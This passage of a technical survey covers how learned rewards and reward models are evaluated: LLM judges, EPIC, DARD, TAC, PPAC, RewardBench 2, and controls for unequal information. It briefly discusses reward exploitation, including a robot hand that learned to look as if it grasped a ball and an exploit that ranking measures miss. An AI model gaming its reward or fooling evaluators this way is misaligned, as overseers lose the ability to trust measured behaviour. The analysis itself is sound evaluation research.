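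Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used a general-purpose language model as the judge. They studied three methods that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and asked GPT-4 whether each policy's summaries were better than those in the dataset. The share of wins showed the same hump, rising and then falling as the policies moved further from their starting point, though the largest model showed little or no decline with one of the methods. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error, so the exact shape of the hump remains uncertain.

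This judge did not supply the training labels, so it could expose errors that the policies had learned from them. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summarisation experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with their method. This makes their result less likely to depend on one particular gold model. But GPT-4.1 nano labelled the training data and judged the final policies, so any bias it has towards certain summaries would have affected both the training and the evaluation.

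Shared errors can occur even when the judge did not supply the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined judges that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. Each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, especially models from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underestimated models more accurate than itself. A judge would also overestimate a policy that learns to exploit an error the two share.

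Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, those ten judges are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. Mixing types of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels. Neither study measured how shared errors change as optimisation gets stronger.

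Human raters are the most direct check, and they can catch a reward model's errors. When other people had improved a summary by shortening it, human raters preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Human raters could therefore notice if optimisation made the summaries too long.

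But human raters can also make the same errors as a reward learned from human feedback. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from such feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. Raters who judge the trained hand from the same images would make the same mistake. Training and supervising raters can reduce other mismatches between their judgments and the researchers'. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and the labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

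Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. For an overoptimisation curve, that set should include answers from heavily optimised policies, because a judge can become less accurate as the answers change. For example, ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, matched the preferences of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate human summaries. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

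## Cheaper measures and how well they predict true return

The rollout method takes many training runs, so researchers have looked for measures that need no policy training on the learned reward. Some compare the learned reward's values with those of the true reward, while others only check whether it ranks runs or answers correctly. These measures take much less compute, but they can replace the rollout method only if they predict its results.

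### EPIC: a distance between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores positive scaling and potential shaping. Computing it requires the true reward, the learned reward, the discount factor and a coverage distribution, which specifies the steps on which to compare the two rewards and the weight of each step.

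The calculation starts by removing any potential shaping. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over two states, S and S′, and an action A, all drawn independently. Shaping lowers the reward of every step out of s by the potential Φ(s). The average reward for steps out of s falls by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term that starts from s′ does the same for the state where the step ends, and the last term removes any constant.

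Suppose a task has only two states, a hall and a corridor, and every step has a true reward of 0. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0 for the hall and 10 for the corridor, shaping changes the reward to 9 for going from hall to corridor, −10 for going back, 0 for staying in the hall and −1 for staying in the corridor. Steps that start in the corridor now average −5.5, steps that start in the hall average 4.5, and all four average −0.5. For the step from hall to corridor, the formula gives

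9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0,

which is the unshaped reward.

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the correlation, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and exactly opposed ones have a distance of 1. Path and Cliff, the two rewards whose optimal policies differ only when the ground is slippery, have a distance of 0.27. EPIC detects the difference even without slips because it also compares the rewards for steps that neither optimal policy takes.

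### The regret bound and its coverage condition

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance guarantees a small regret:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the behaviour of two policies, the best one for the true reward and the best one for the learned reward. At every point in a run, the probability that either policy takes a given step must be at most K times that step's weight in the coverage distribution. If one of the policies is certain to take a step whose weight is 1 in 1,000, K must be at least 1,000. If the coverage distribution omits that step, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

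Unlike a rollout result, the bound holds in every environment that meets the coverage condition, but it is very loose. If the true reward of every step is either 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when D is below 1/(8K), which is 0.125 even with perfect coverage (K = 1). D also gives no lower bound on regret, because regret is zero where an agent's actions make no difference, however far apart the rewards are.

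Finding K exactly requires computing the two optimal policies, which EPIC was designed to avoid. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of all plausible steps. In a task with finitely many states, uniform weights always satisfy the condition, but K may then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000.

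### Distances in the maze, and a reward built to fool them

Gleave and colleagues computed EPIC distances from the true reward in their maze task, PointMaze. They took the coverage distribution from runs of a random policy, an expert policy, or a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
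| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

Under all three coverage distributions, the distance separates the two usable rewards from the two AIRL rewards, which had failed to train successful new policies in either maze. Distance and regret also rose and fell together during reward learning. The distance was less reliable for choosing between the two usable rewards. The reward learned from true reward values is closer to the true reward in every column, but the reward learned from comparisons produced better policies after the wall moved.

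A simpler measure, based on the correlation between the learned and true returns of whole runs, depended much more on coverage than EPIC did. With random coverage, the state-only AIRL reward was 22 times as far from the true reward as the comparison reward was by this measure, but with expert coverage it was only about 1.5 times as far. The ratios for EPIC were about 8 and 5.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, so that these measures would misjudge it. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it had an average true return of −30.4, about as bad as those trained on the worse AIRL reward. But a random policy rarely reaches the spot and an expert almost never does, so with either kind of coverage Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned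 rewards do. Only the mixture makes the difference visible, because the mixed runs often get round the wall and then wander away from the goal.

Mirage is consistent with the regret bound. The best policy for Mirage goes to a place where the coverage distribution has almost no weight, so K is very large and the bound allows almost any regret. The rollout method finds the fault without requiring a choice of coverage distribution, because optimisation searches for high learned rewards and the agent can reach this one.

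### DARD: leaving out impossible steps

Broad coverage causes a different problem when the reward is a neural network. EPIC draws the states S and S′ independently, so it needs rewards for steps that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A network that was never trained on such steps gives them arbitrary rewards, and the formula mixes these rewards into the adjusted rewards of ordinary steps.

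Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this. DARD keeps the Pearson distance but changes the first part of the calculation to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ a state that could follow s′. A model of the environment's transitions, which may itself be learned, supplies both. Shaping still cancels, because the potentials of S′ and S″ each enter twice with opposite signs. The last term can pair an S′ with an S″ that the agent could not reach from it in one step, but such steps are much closer to possible ones than a jump across the room.

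Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on simulated navigation with several agents and on a simulated robot arm. They report that DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards significantly better than the other measures they tested, and that impossible steps could make EPIC ineffective.

The tradeoff is that DARD is less robust than EPIC to changes in the environment. If a door is locked when the experimenter builds the transition model and someone opens it later, the DARD comparison will not have covered the rewards for going through it. DARD therefore suits tasks such as robot control, where the physics is unlikely to change between learning and use.

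### TAC: ranking whole runs

EPIC and DARD require numerical values of the true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires only a ranking of complete runs, or trajectories, and people could provide that ranking. TAC is Kendall's τ between that ranking and the ranking by learned return, so it ranges from −1 when the two rankings are reversed to 1 when they are identical. All the trajectories must start in the same state, because shaping would otherwise add different amounts to their returns and could change their order.

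*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) uses TAC to evaluate rewards for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control. Besides the resources that training requires, it gives two reasons for preferring TAC to policy training. First, TAC reflects how a reward ranks all the trajectories, whereas a trained policy shows only the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. Second, the paper aims to produce rewards that agree with the true reward, which is different from producing rewards that can train a policy.

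However, anyone who optimises the reward will get the behaviour it ranks highest. The paper computes TAC on 500 trajectories from checkpoints of a policy being trained on the true reward, and that training does not encourage the policy to exploit faults in a different reward. Suppose a learned reward ranks all 500 correctly but would give its highest score to an exploit that the true reward ranks last. TAC would be 1 on the original set. If the exploit were added, only 500 of the 125,250 pairs would be in the wrong order and TAC would still be 0.992, but an agent that successfully optimised this reward would settle on the exploit.

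A low TAC is better evidence, because it means the reward misranks ordinary behaviour too. In the pandemic task, a language model wrote reward functions from an extremely detailed description of the true reward. For one of the two true rewards, these functions had an average TAC of −0.14, no better than a random ranking.

### PPAC: ranking policies

In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed a measure that needs neither the true reward nor a ready-made ranking. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of runs in which one run is preferred to the other:

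1. Estimate from the preferred runs how good each action is for an agent that afterwards behaves like the expert.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected runs.
3. Shift this policy gradually towards the actions with the higher estimates, saving a series of policies along the way.
4. Run each saved policy and add up the learned reward it earns.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, between the order of the series and the order of those learned returns. Average the result over starting states.

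A good reward should give each policy in the series a higher score than the one before it. PPAC involves training policies, but the same series can be used to test every reward, so each additional reward takes little extra compute.

The proof that the policies keep improving assumes that one optimal expert produced all the preferred runs and one worse policy produced all the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues nearly met this condition in their tests by taking the preferred runs from a fully trained policy. In ordinary preference data, the preferred run is only the better of two and may still be poor, in which case PPAC would treat mediocre behaviour as the standard.

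The tests used five constructed rewards in two tasks, a grid in which the agent needs a key to open a door, and the running robot HalfCheetah:

| Reward | PPAC, key and door | PPAC, HalfCheetah | TAC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
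| Constant or random reward | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

TAC was unlikely to separate the first four rewards here, because the runs came from only two policies, one good and one mediocre. With 500 trajectories from many checkpoints, it could have made finer distinctions. Wang and colleagues also tried STARC, which generalises EPIC and DARD and uses the true reward. In HalfCheetah, the shaped reward came out further from the true reward than the reward with the small bonus did. In theory, shaping does not affect STARC, so the error probably came from how they estimated it.

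No one trained policies on the five rewards, so the table shows that PPAC recovers an intended order, which is a weaker result than predicting true return. A small bonus for a second goal may not change the best policy, and the rollout method would then find zero regret for a reward with a PPAC of 0.64. Wang and colleagues warn that a high PPAC is evidence for a reward only within the behaviour that the runs cover.

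### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench 2

For language models, the usual low-compute measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. It requires only labelled answers. Some benchmarks make the task harder by comparing each preferred answer with several rejected ones.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind with 1,865 prompts. They cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, keeping to the question, and questions with several equally good answers. Except in that last group, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Testing a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about 8 minutes, while each PPO run in the paper's comparison took two days on 16 graphics processors.

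Reward models' benchmark scores predicted their best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick one answer per prompt. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test result of the answers it picked.

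This case favours the benchmark, since picking the best of 16 answers is much like picking the best of 4, and n = 16 is light optimisation, with a KL of at most 1.84. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. Stronger models gave more right answers among their 16, so the reward models had fewer wrong answers to reject and the results were less informative.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and averaged the scores over nine tests. The model's average before PPO was 54.1. The best-of-16 results below come from a different set of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

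| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's lineage, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three from the policy's lineage, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the policy's lineage, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
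| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models based on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Among the nine models in the first row, a benchmark score 19 points higher brought no gain after PPO. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that Malik and colleagues deliberately degraded by flipping preferences.

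Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages here, even though both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, and other accuracy benchmarks also failed to predict it. The experiments don't establish why lineage matters, and they cover one policy and only three reward models from outside its lineage, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using that reward model itself.

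The PPO results also come from the best checkpoint of each run. A reward model that helped at first but led to overoptimisation later would still do well in this comparison, so even the PPO half of the study leaves out part of what the rollout method can measure.

### Why accurate reward models can train poorly

Wen and colleagues (2024) examined whether scores on accuracy benchmarks correlate with later results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) cite several earlier studies and describe the correlation with performance after RLHF as often weak.

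In one of those studies, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's answers to a prompt, even if it ranks them perfectly. Accuracy doesn't measure this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. The initial policy gradient towards the good answer is then a quarter of the gap between their scores. With scores of 1 and 0 it is 0.25, and with scores of 0.51 and 0.50 it is 0.0025, a hundred times weaker. Pairwise accuracy is 100% in both cases, and best-of-n picks the same answers. With a KL penalty, the gap also affects where training ends up. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the good answer almost always in the first case but only 55% of the time in the second. Multiplying every score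 by 100 would fix this example, but not a reward model whose scores are far apart on some prompts and close together on others.

Pairwise accuracy also counts every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues argue that some errors are harmless and a few even help. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy is initially more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. When they optimised the true reward, the policy first settled on the mediocre answer for a long time. It went directly to the best answer when they instead used a faulty reward that scored the mediocre answer at −1. They proved, for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start.

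They used this theory to define harm-aware accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong order as an error when every rejected answer scores below the average for the policy's own answers, because training will usually make such answers rarer anyway. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.4, and the policy's answers 0.6 on average. This order is an error under pairwise accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. That can be too lenient, because the preferred answer is also below average, so training would tend to make it rarer too, even if it were the best answer available.

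Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement. But the correlation between harm-aware accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.29 when there is no true relationship, so the advantage for any single language model could easily be luck. The evidence for harm-aware accuracy is that its advantage recurred across models, datasets and ways of scoring the result.

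Both kinds of accuracy predicted the improvement much better when Shang and colleagues measured them on the prompts used for reinforcement learning than on RewardBench 2. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently improve the predictions.

### When optimisation is still necessary

Measures that take little compute work best for rejecting rewards. A reward model that puts most ordinary answers in the wrong order, or a learned reward with a large EPIC distance on realistic steps, is unlikely to be worth a training run. A large distance does not guarantee regret, so this will sometimes reject a good reward, but a developer with many candidates can accept that loss.

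A measure that doesn't require training an agent can also be enough to accept a reward if it covers everything the agent might do. In a small task with a known true reward, an experimenter can compare the rewards of every possible step and may find faults that a rollout in one environment would miss, as with Path and Cliff. The same applies to best-of-n with a small n. If people have judged all 16 answers to each prompt in a representative set, an experimenter can apply the rollout method without any training by looking up how good the reward model's picks are.

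Developers still need training runs to choose among several decent reward models for reinforcement learning, preferably with the policy and settings they intend to use. They also need training runs to find a fault that appears only in behaviour missing from the test data, such as the spinning of the robot arm in Tien and colleagues' study.

Combining the two approaches can avoid some training runs. An experimenter could train policies on a few shortlisted rewards and add their runs to the coverage distribution or the test comparisons. With Mirage, a single successful run would give weight to the spot behind the wall, and EPIC could then detect the same fault in later candidates without another training run. It would still miss any new fault that leads the agent somewhere else.

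## Comparing models that were given different information

If a policy trained on one learned reward reliably achieves a higher true return than a policy trained on another, the first reward is the better one to optimise in that environment. That does not show that the method used to learn it is better. In the maze study by Gleave and colleagues, for example, the comparison model and AIRL learned from different kinds of data, so the difference in their returns reflects the data as well as the methods.

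### Kinds of extra information

| Extra information | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More data | One model trains on 60,000 comparisons and another on 12,000 | Train both on the same comparisons |
| Richer feedback | People explain their choices to one model and only pick an answer for the other | Add the explanations to the other model's training in some simple way |
| Known dynamics | One method plans with the exact transition probabilities and another has to estimate them | Supply both with the same transition model |
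| True rewards on some tasks | One method sees what the demonstrator wanted in earlier tasks | Supply those rewards to both, or to neither |
| Number of groups | One method starts out knowing that the data come from three kinds of people | Tell both, or make both estimate it |
| A stronger pretrained model | One reward model starts from a larger language model, or learns from one | Use the same starting model and the same teacher |
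| Settings tuned on the true reward | Engineers pick one method's learning rate by checking the true return | Use the same tuning signal and number of trials for both |

Models may also differ in whether they were given participant labels, which identify who produced each record. A matched-information comparison removes all these differences by giving every model the same data, labels and tuning signals.

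### Why information should help, and why it sometimes doesn't

Decision theory has a simple result about free information: it cannot lower the expected return of an ideal decision-maker. Let U(a) be the return from action a, and let S be a signal that the decision-maker sees before choosing. Then

maxₐ E[U(a)] ≤ E[maxₐ E[U(a) | S]].

The left side is the best expected return without the signal. Someone who has seen the signal can still take the action they would have taken without it, which earns the same expected return. Choosing the best action for each signal therefore earns at least as much on average.

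Suppose the office in the parcel task is locked half the time, and the robot earns nothing if it goes there and finds it locked. Going to the office earns 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 on average, so the robot uses the front door, which earns 6. Now suppose a caretaker tells the robot whether the office is open and is right 80% of the time. After hearing "open", the robot expects 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 from the office and goes there. After hearing "locked", it uses the front door. Its average return rises to 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.6. On one delivery in ten, the caretaker wrongly says the office is open and the robot gets 0 instead of 6, but the result concerns only the average return.

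But the robot's beliefs about the caretaker have to be correct. If the caretaker is only guessing and the robot still trusts the reports, the robot's average return is 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.25, which is lower than if it ignored them.

Reward learning algorithms can make the same mistake about people. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied the "rationality coefficient", a number that multiplies the rewards in the Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry formulas. At 0 the person chooses at random, and at high values they almost never make mistakes. Suppose someone comparing two clips mistakenly picks the one whose true reward is lower by 1. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 0.27 if the coefficient is 1 and 0.00005 if it is 10, so an algorithm that assumes 10 will nearly rule out the true reward after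 one mistake. In simulated grids, overestimating the coefficient did much more damage than underestimating it.

Real learners also have limited data and imperfect training. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, for example, distractor features led to worse policies, although an ideal learner would have ignored them. When a model does worse with extra information, the usual explanation is a fault in the learner or bad luck, and a better learner might benefit from the same information.

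### A two-by-two design

To separate a method's contribution from that of its data, an experimenter can run the old and the new method both with and without the extra information. These true returns are invented:

| | Without the information | With the information | Gain from information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| New method | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Gain from method | 1 | 2 | |

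A paper that compared only the old method without the information to the new method with it would report a gain of 14 points, most of which comes from the information. Giving the old method the information adds 12 points, and then switching to the new method adds 2. In the other order, switching methods adds 1 point and the information adds 13.

The information raises the new method's score by one point more than it raises the old method's. This difference is called an interaction, and it is hard to measure because it combines the errors of all four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 1, the standard error is 1.4 for a gain between two scores and 2 for the interaction. The gain of 14 would then be beyond doubt, but there would be no good evidence that the new method is better.

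Interactions can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) compared formulas for turning the classifier's output, D, into a reward. AIRL's formula worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while −ln(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from people. A researcher who used only one kind of demonstration would have recommended a formula that is worse for the other.

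Researchers most often leave out the cell for the old method with the information, because the old method may have no way of using it. To fill that cell, they have to extend the old method, ideally in a simple way chosen before they see any results. Otherwise, they may choose a weak extension that makes the new method look good.

### Learning how a demonstrator plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an algorithm can learn a person's planning errors along with their reward. In their example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes the student plans well, apart from random slips, cannot account for the misjudgement and may infer the wrong goal.

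Demonstrations alone are not enough to infer both the demonstrator's reward and how they plan, because a planner who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore tried adding two things: knowledge of the true reward on some tasks, and the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

They simulated twelve demonstrators on random 14 × 14 grids. One was optimal. Two valued immediate rewards too highly. The "naive" one gave in to temptations on the way, while the "sophisticated" one foresaw them and took a detour. Another looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and another was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. They modelled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network that approximates value iteration.

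Each method received 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies, but the other information differed:

- Algorithm 1 also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the policies. It trained the planning network on those and then used the frozen network to infer the other 1,000 rewards.
- Algorithm 2 received no true rewards for the demonstrator's tasks. It trained the network on 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations.
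- Two baselines trained the network on simulated agents, either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and then froze it and inferred the rewards.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward obtained, as a percentage of the maximum. This is the rollout method with a planner in place of trial-and-error training. The table shows their results averaged over ten seeds and the demonstrators in each group.

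| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, assumes optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Baseline, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1, known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2, no known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner instead of the network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Algorithm 1 uses the same procedure as the baselines, but its network learned from the real demonstrator instead of a simulated one. Its advantage of 22.5 points over the optimal baseline and 9.8 over the Boltzmann baseline therefore comes from that information. Algorithm 2 had the same information as the optimal baseline. Shah and colleagues point out that the two would be identical without Algorithm 2's final step of adjusting the network and rewards together. The 19.4-point gain over the optimal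 baseline therefore comes from the method.

These results fill three cells of a two-by-two design. The missing cell is a method that uses the known rewards and also adjusts the network and rewards together. Without it, we cannot attribute the 3.1-point difference between Algorithms 1 and 2 to the known rewards, because the two algorithms also differ in procedure.

Algorithm 1's average lead also depends on just two demonstrators. It obtained 98.5% with the noisy naive demonstrator and 98.8% with the noisy sophisticated one, while Algorithm 2 obtained 75.8% and 77.0%. Algorithm 2 was slightly ahead on average over the other ten, at 88.4% against 87.7%. With the overconfident demonstrator, it obtained 86.7% and Algorithm 1 obtained 82.1%. Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 2 benefits from starting with an optimal planner, since most of the demonstrators were close to optimal. The result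 on free information still holds, because an ideal learner with the known rewards could also have assumed that the demonstrators were close to optimal.

The assumption of near-optimality mattered far more than the known rewards. When Shah and colleagues removed the initial training on optimal agents, Algorithm 2 obtained only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet with the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the full version, so judging the two by prediction would have favoured the one whose learned reward was almost useless.

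The exact planner had an advantage because it used the correct transition probabilities, whereas the network had to learn an approximation. With the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner obtained 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, which matches the table entry for a variant that alternates between adjusting the network and the rewards.) Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation loses much more performance than learning the biases gains. Their results support this for noise-free demonstrators. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner relied on a wrong assumption about the demonstrator and averaged only 48.1%, so an exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a more informative comparison.

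### Equal numbers of answers, equal effort, equal information

Comparing kinds of feedback requires a common budget, and the choice of budget can change which kind performs best. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They translated every answer into statements that one course of behaviour is at least as good as another, and measured how many possible rewards remained consistent with those statements. Demonstrations left the fewest possible rewards with five answers of each kind in a small grid, but comparisons left the fewest with unlimited answers.

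An optimal demonstration implies that each action was at least as good as every alternative. If it has ten steps with four possible actions at each, we learn 30 such facts, three per step, but only one from a comparison. However, comparisons can rank any two runs, including two bad ones, while demonstrations show only what is best from a given starting point. Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons have this advantage when people never err.

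Giving the same number of answers to different types of question rarely takes the same effort. Christiano and colleagues collected about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or about four seconds each. If a demonstration takes a minute, five demonstrations take as long as 75 comparisons, so testing five demonstrations against five comparisons gives little evidence about which is the better use of that time. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their study ignores the time and mental effort that different questions take.

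Effort also affects the quality of answers. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when the person is reliable, but less informative when they often make mistakes. A careless demonstrator can choose from many uninformative actions. A well-chosen comparison has only two options, so even an unreliable answer provides some information.

In their main experiments, Ghosal and colleagues estimated the rationality coefficient from 20 extra answers, five for each of four known reward functions. They then asked five questions about the unknown reward. The default method, which assumed a coefficient of 1, used only the answers to those five questions. The comparison shows that calibration helps, but not that it is the best use of 20 extra answers. An equal-effort control would ask the person all 25 questions about the unknown reward.

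The researchers also tested calibration with seven people, using each person's answers for four known rewards to interpret their answers for a fifth. Calibration improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to easier interfaces.

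Models trained on the same number of answers from the same people can still have received different information. Larian and colleagues also developed a method for choosing informative environments and questions, and compared it with random choice under the same budget. In ten environments that neither method had used for teaching, theirs had zero or near-zero regret, while random choice had clearly higher regret. But their method assumes a teacher who knows the true reward and uses it to choose what to show the learner. An expert designing lessons could use it, but a robot that has to question a person without knowing the answers in advance could not.

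To compare kinds of feedback at equal information, an experimenter could collect answers of each kind until the same share of possible rewards remains. The experimenter could then compare what each kind cost to collect, and use true return to check whether the remaining errors are equally harmful. They may not be, because two sets of possible rewards can be the same size and still lead to very different policies.

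### Tuning on the true reward

An algorithm that never sees the true reward can still benefit from it if engineers use it to choose the algorithm's settings. They try many learning rates, network sizes and training lengths, and keep those with the highest true return. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) describes this as common practice in imitation learning, where algorithms are supposed to work without a reward function. Someone who had no reward function could not tune an algorithm this way.

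To measure the effect, Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents with three algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks. For each algorithm and task, they simulated 100 practitioners, each of whom tried 25 randomly chosen settings and kept the best. Some judged the settings by true return, and others by substitutes such as how closely the agent's actions or the situations it encountered matched the demonstrations.

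With settings chosen by true return, all three algorithms matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. On four tasks with a robotic hand, all three did much worse when the practitioners used substitutes for true return. The best substitute was the match between situations. Practitioners who used it to choose both the algorithm and its settings came close to the demonstrator's return on average. The learned reward was a poor guide to settings, usually worse than the match between actions. In adversarial methods, this reward changes throughout training, so totals from different runs are not comparable.

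Practitioners can also borrow settings from another task whose reward they know. In the table below, the borrowed settings come from Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. The table includes two algorithms, one that copies the demonstrator's actions and one that is adversarial. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Robotic hand task | Copying, tuned on this task | Adversarial, tuned on this task | Copying, settings from Hopper | Adversarial, settings from Hopper |
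|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Hammering a nail | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| Turning a pen | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Moving an object | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

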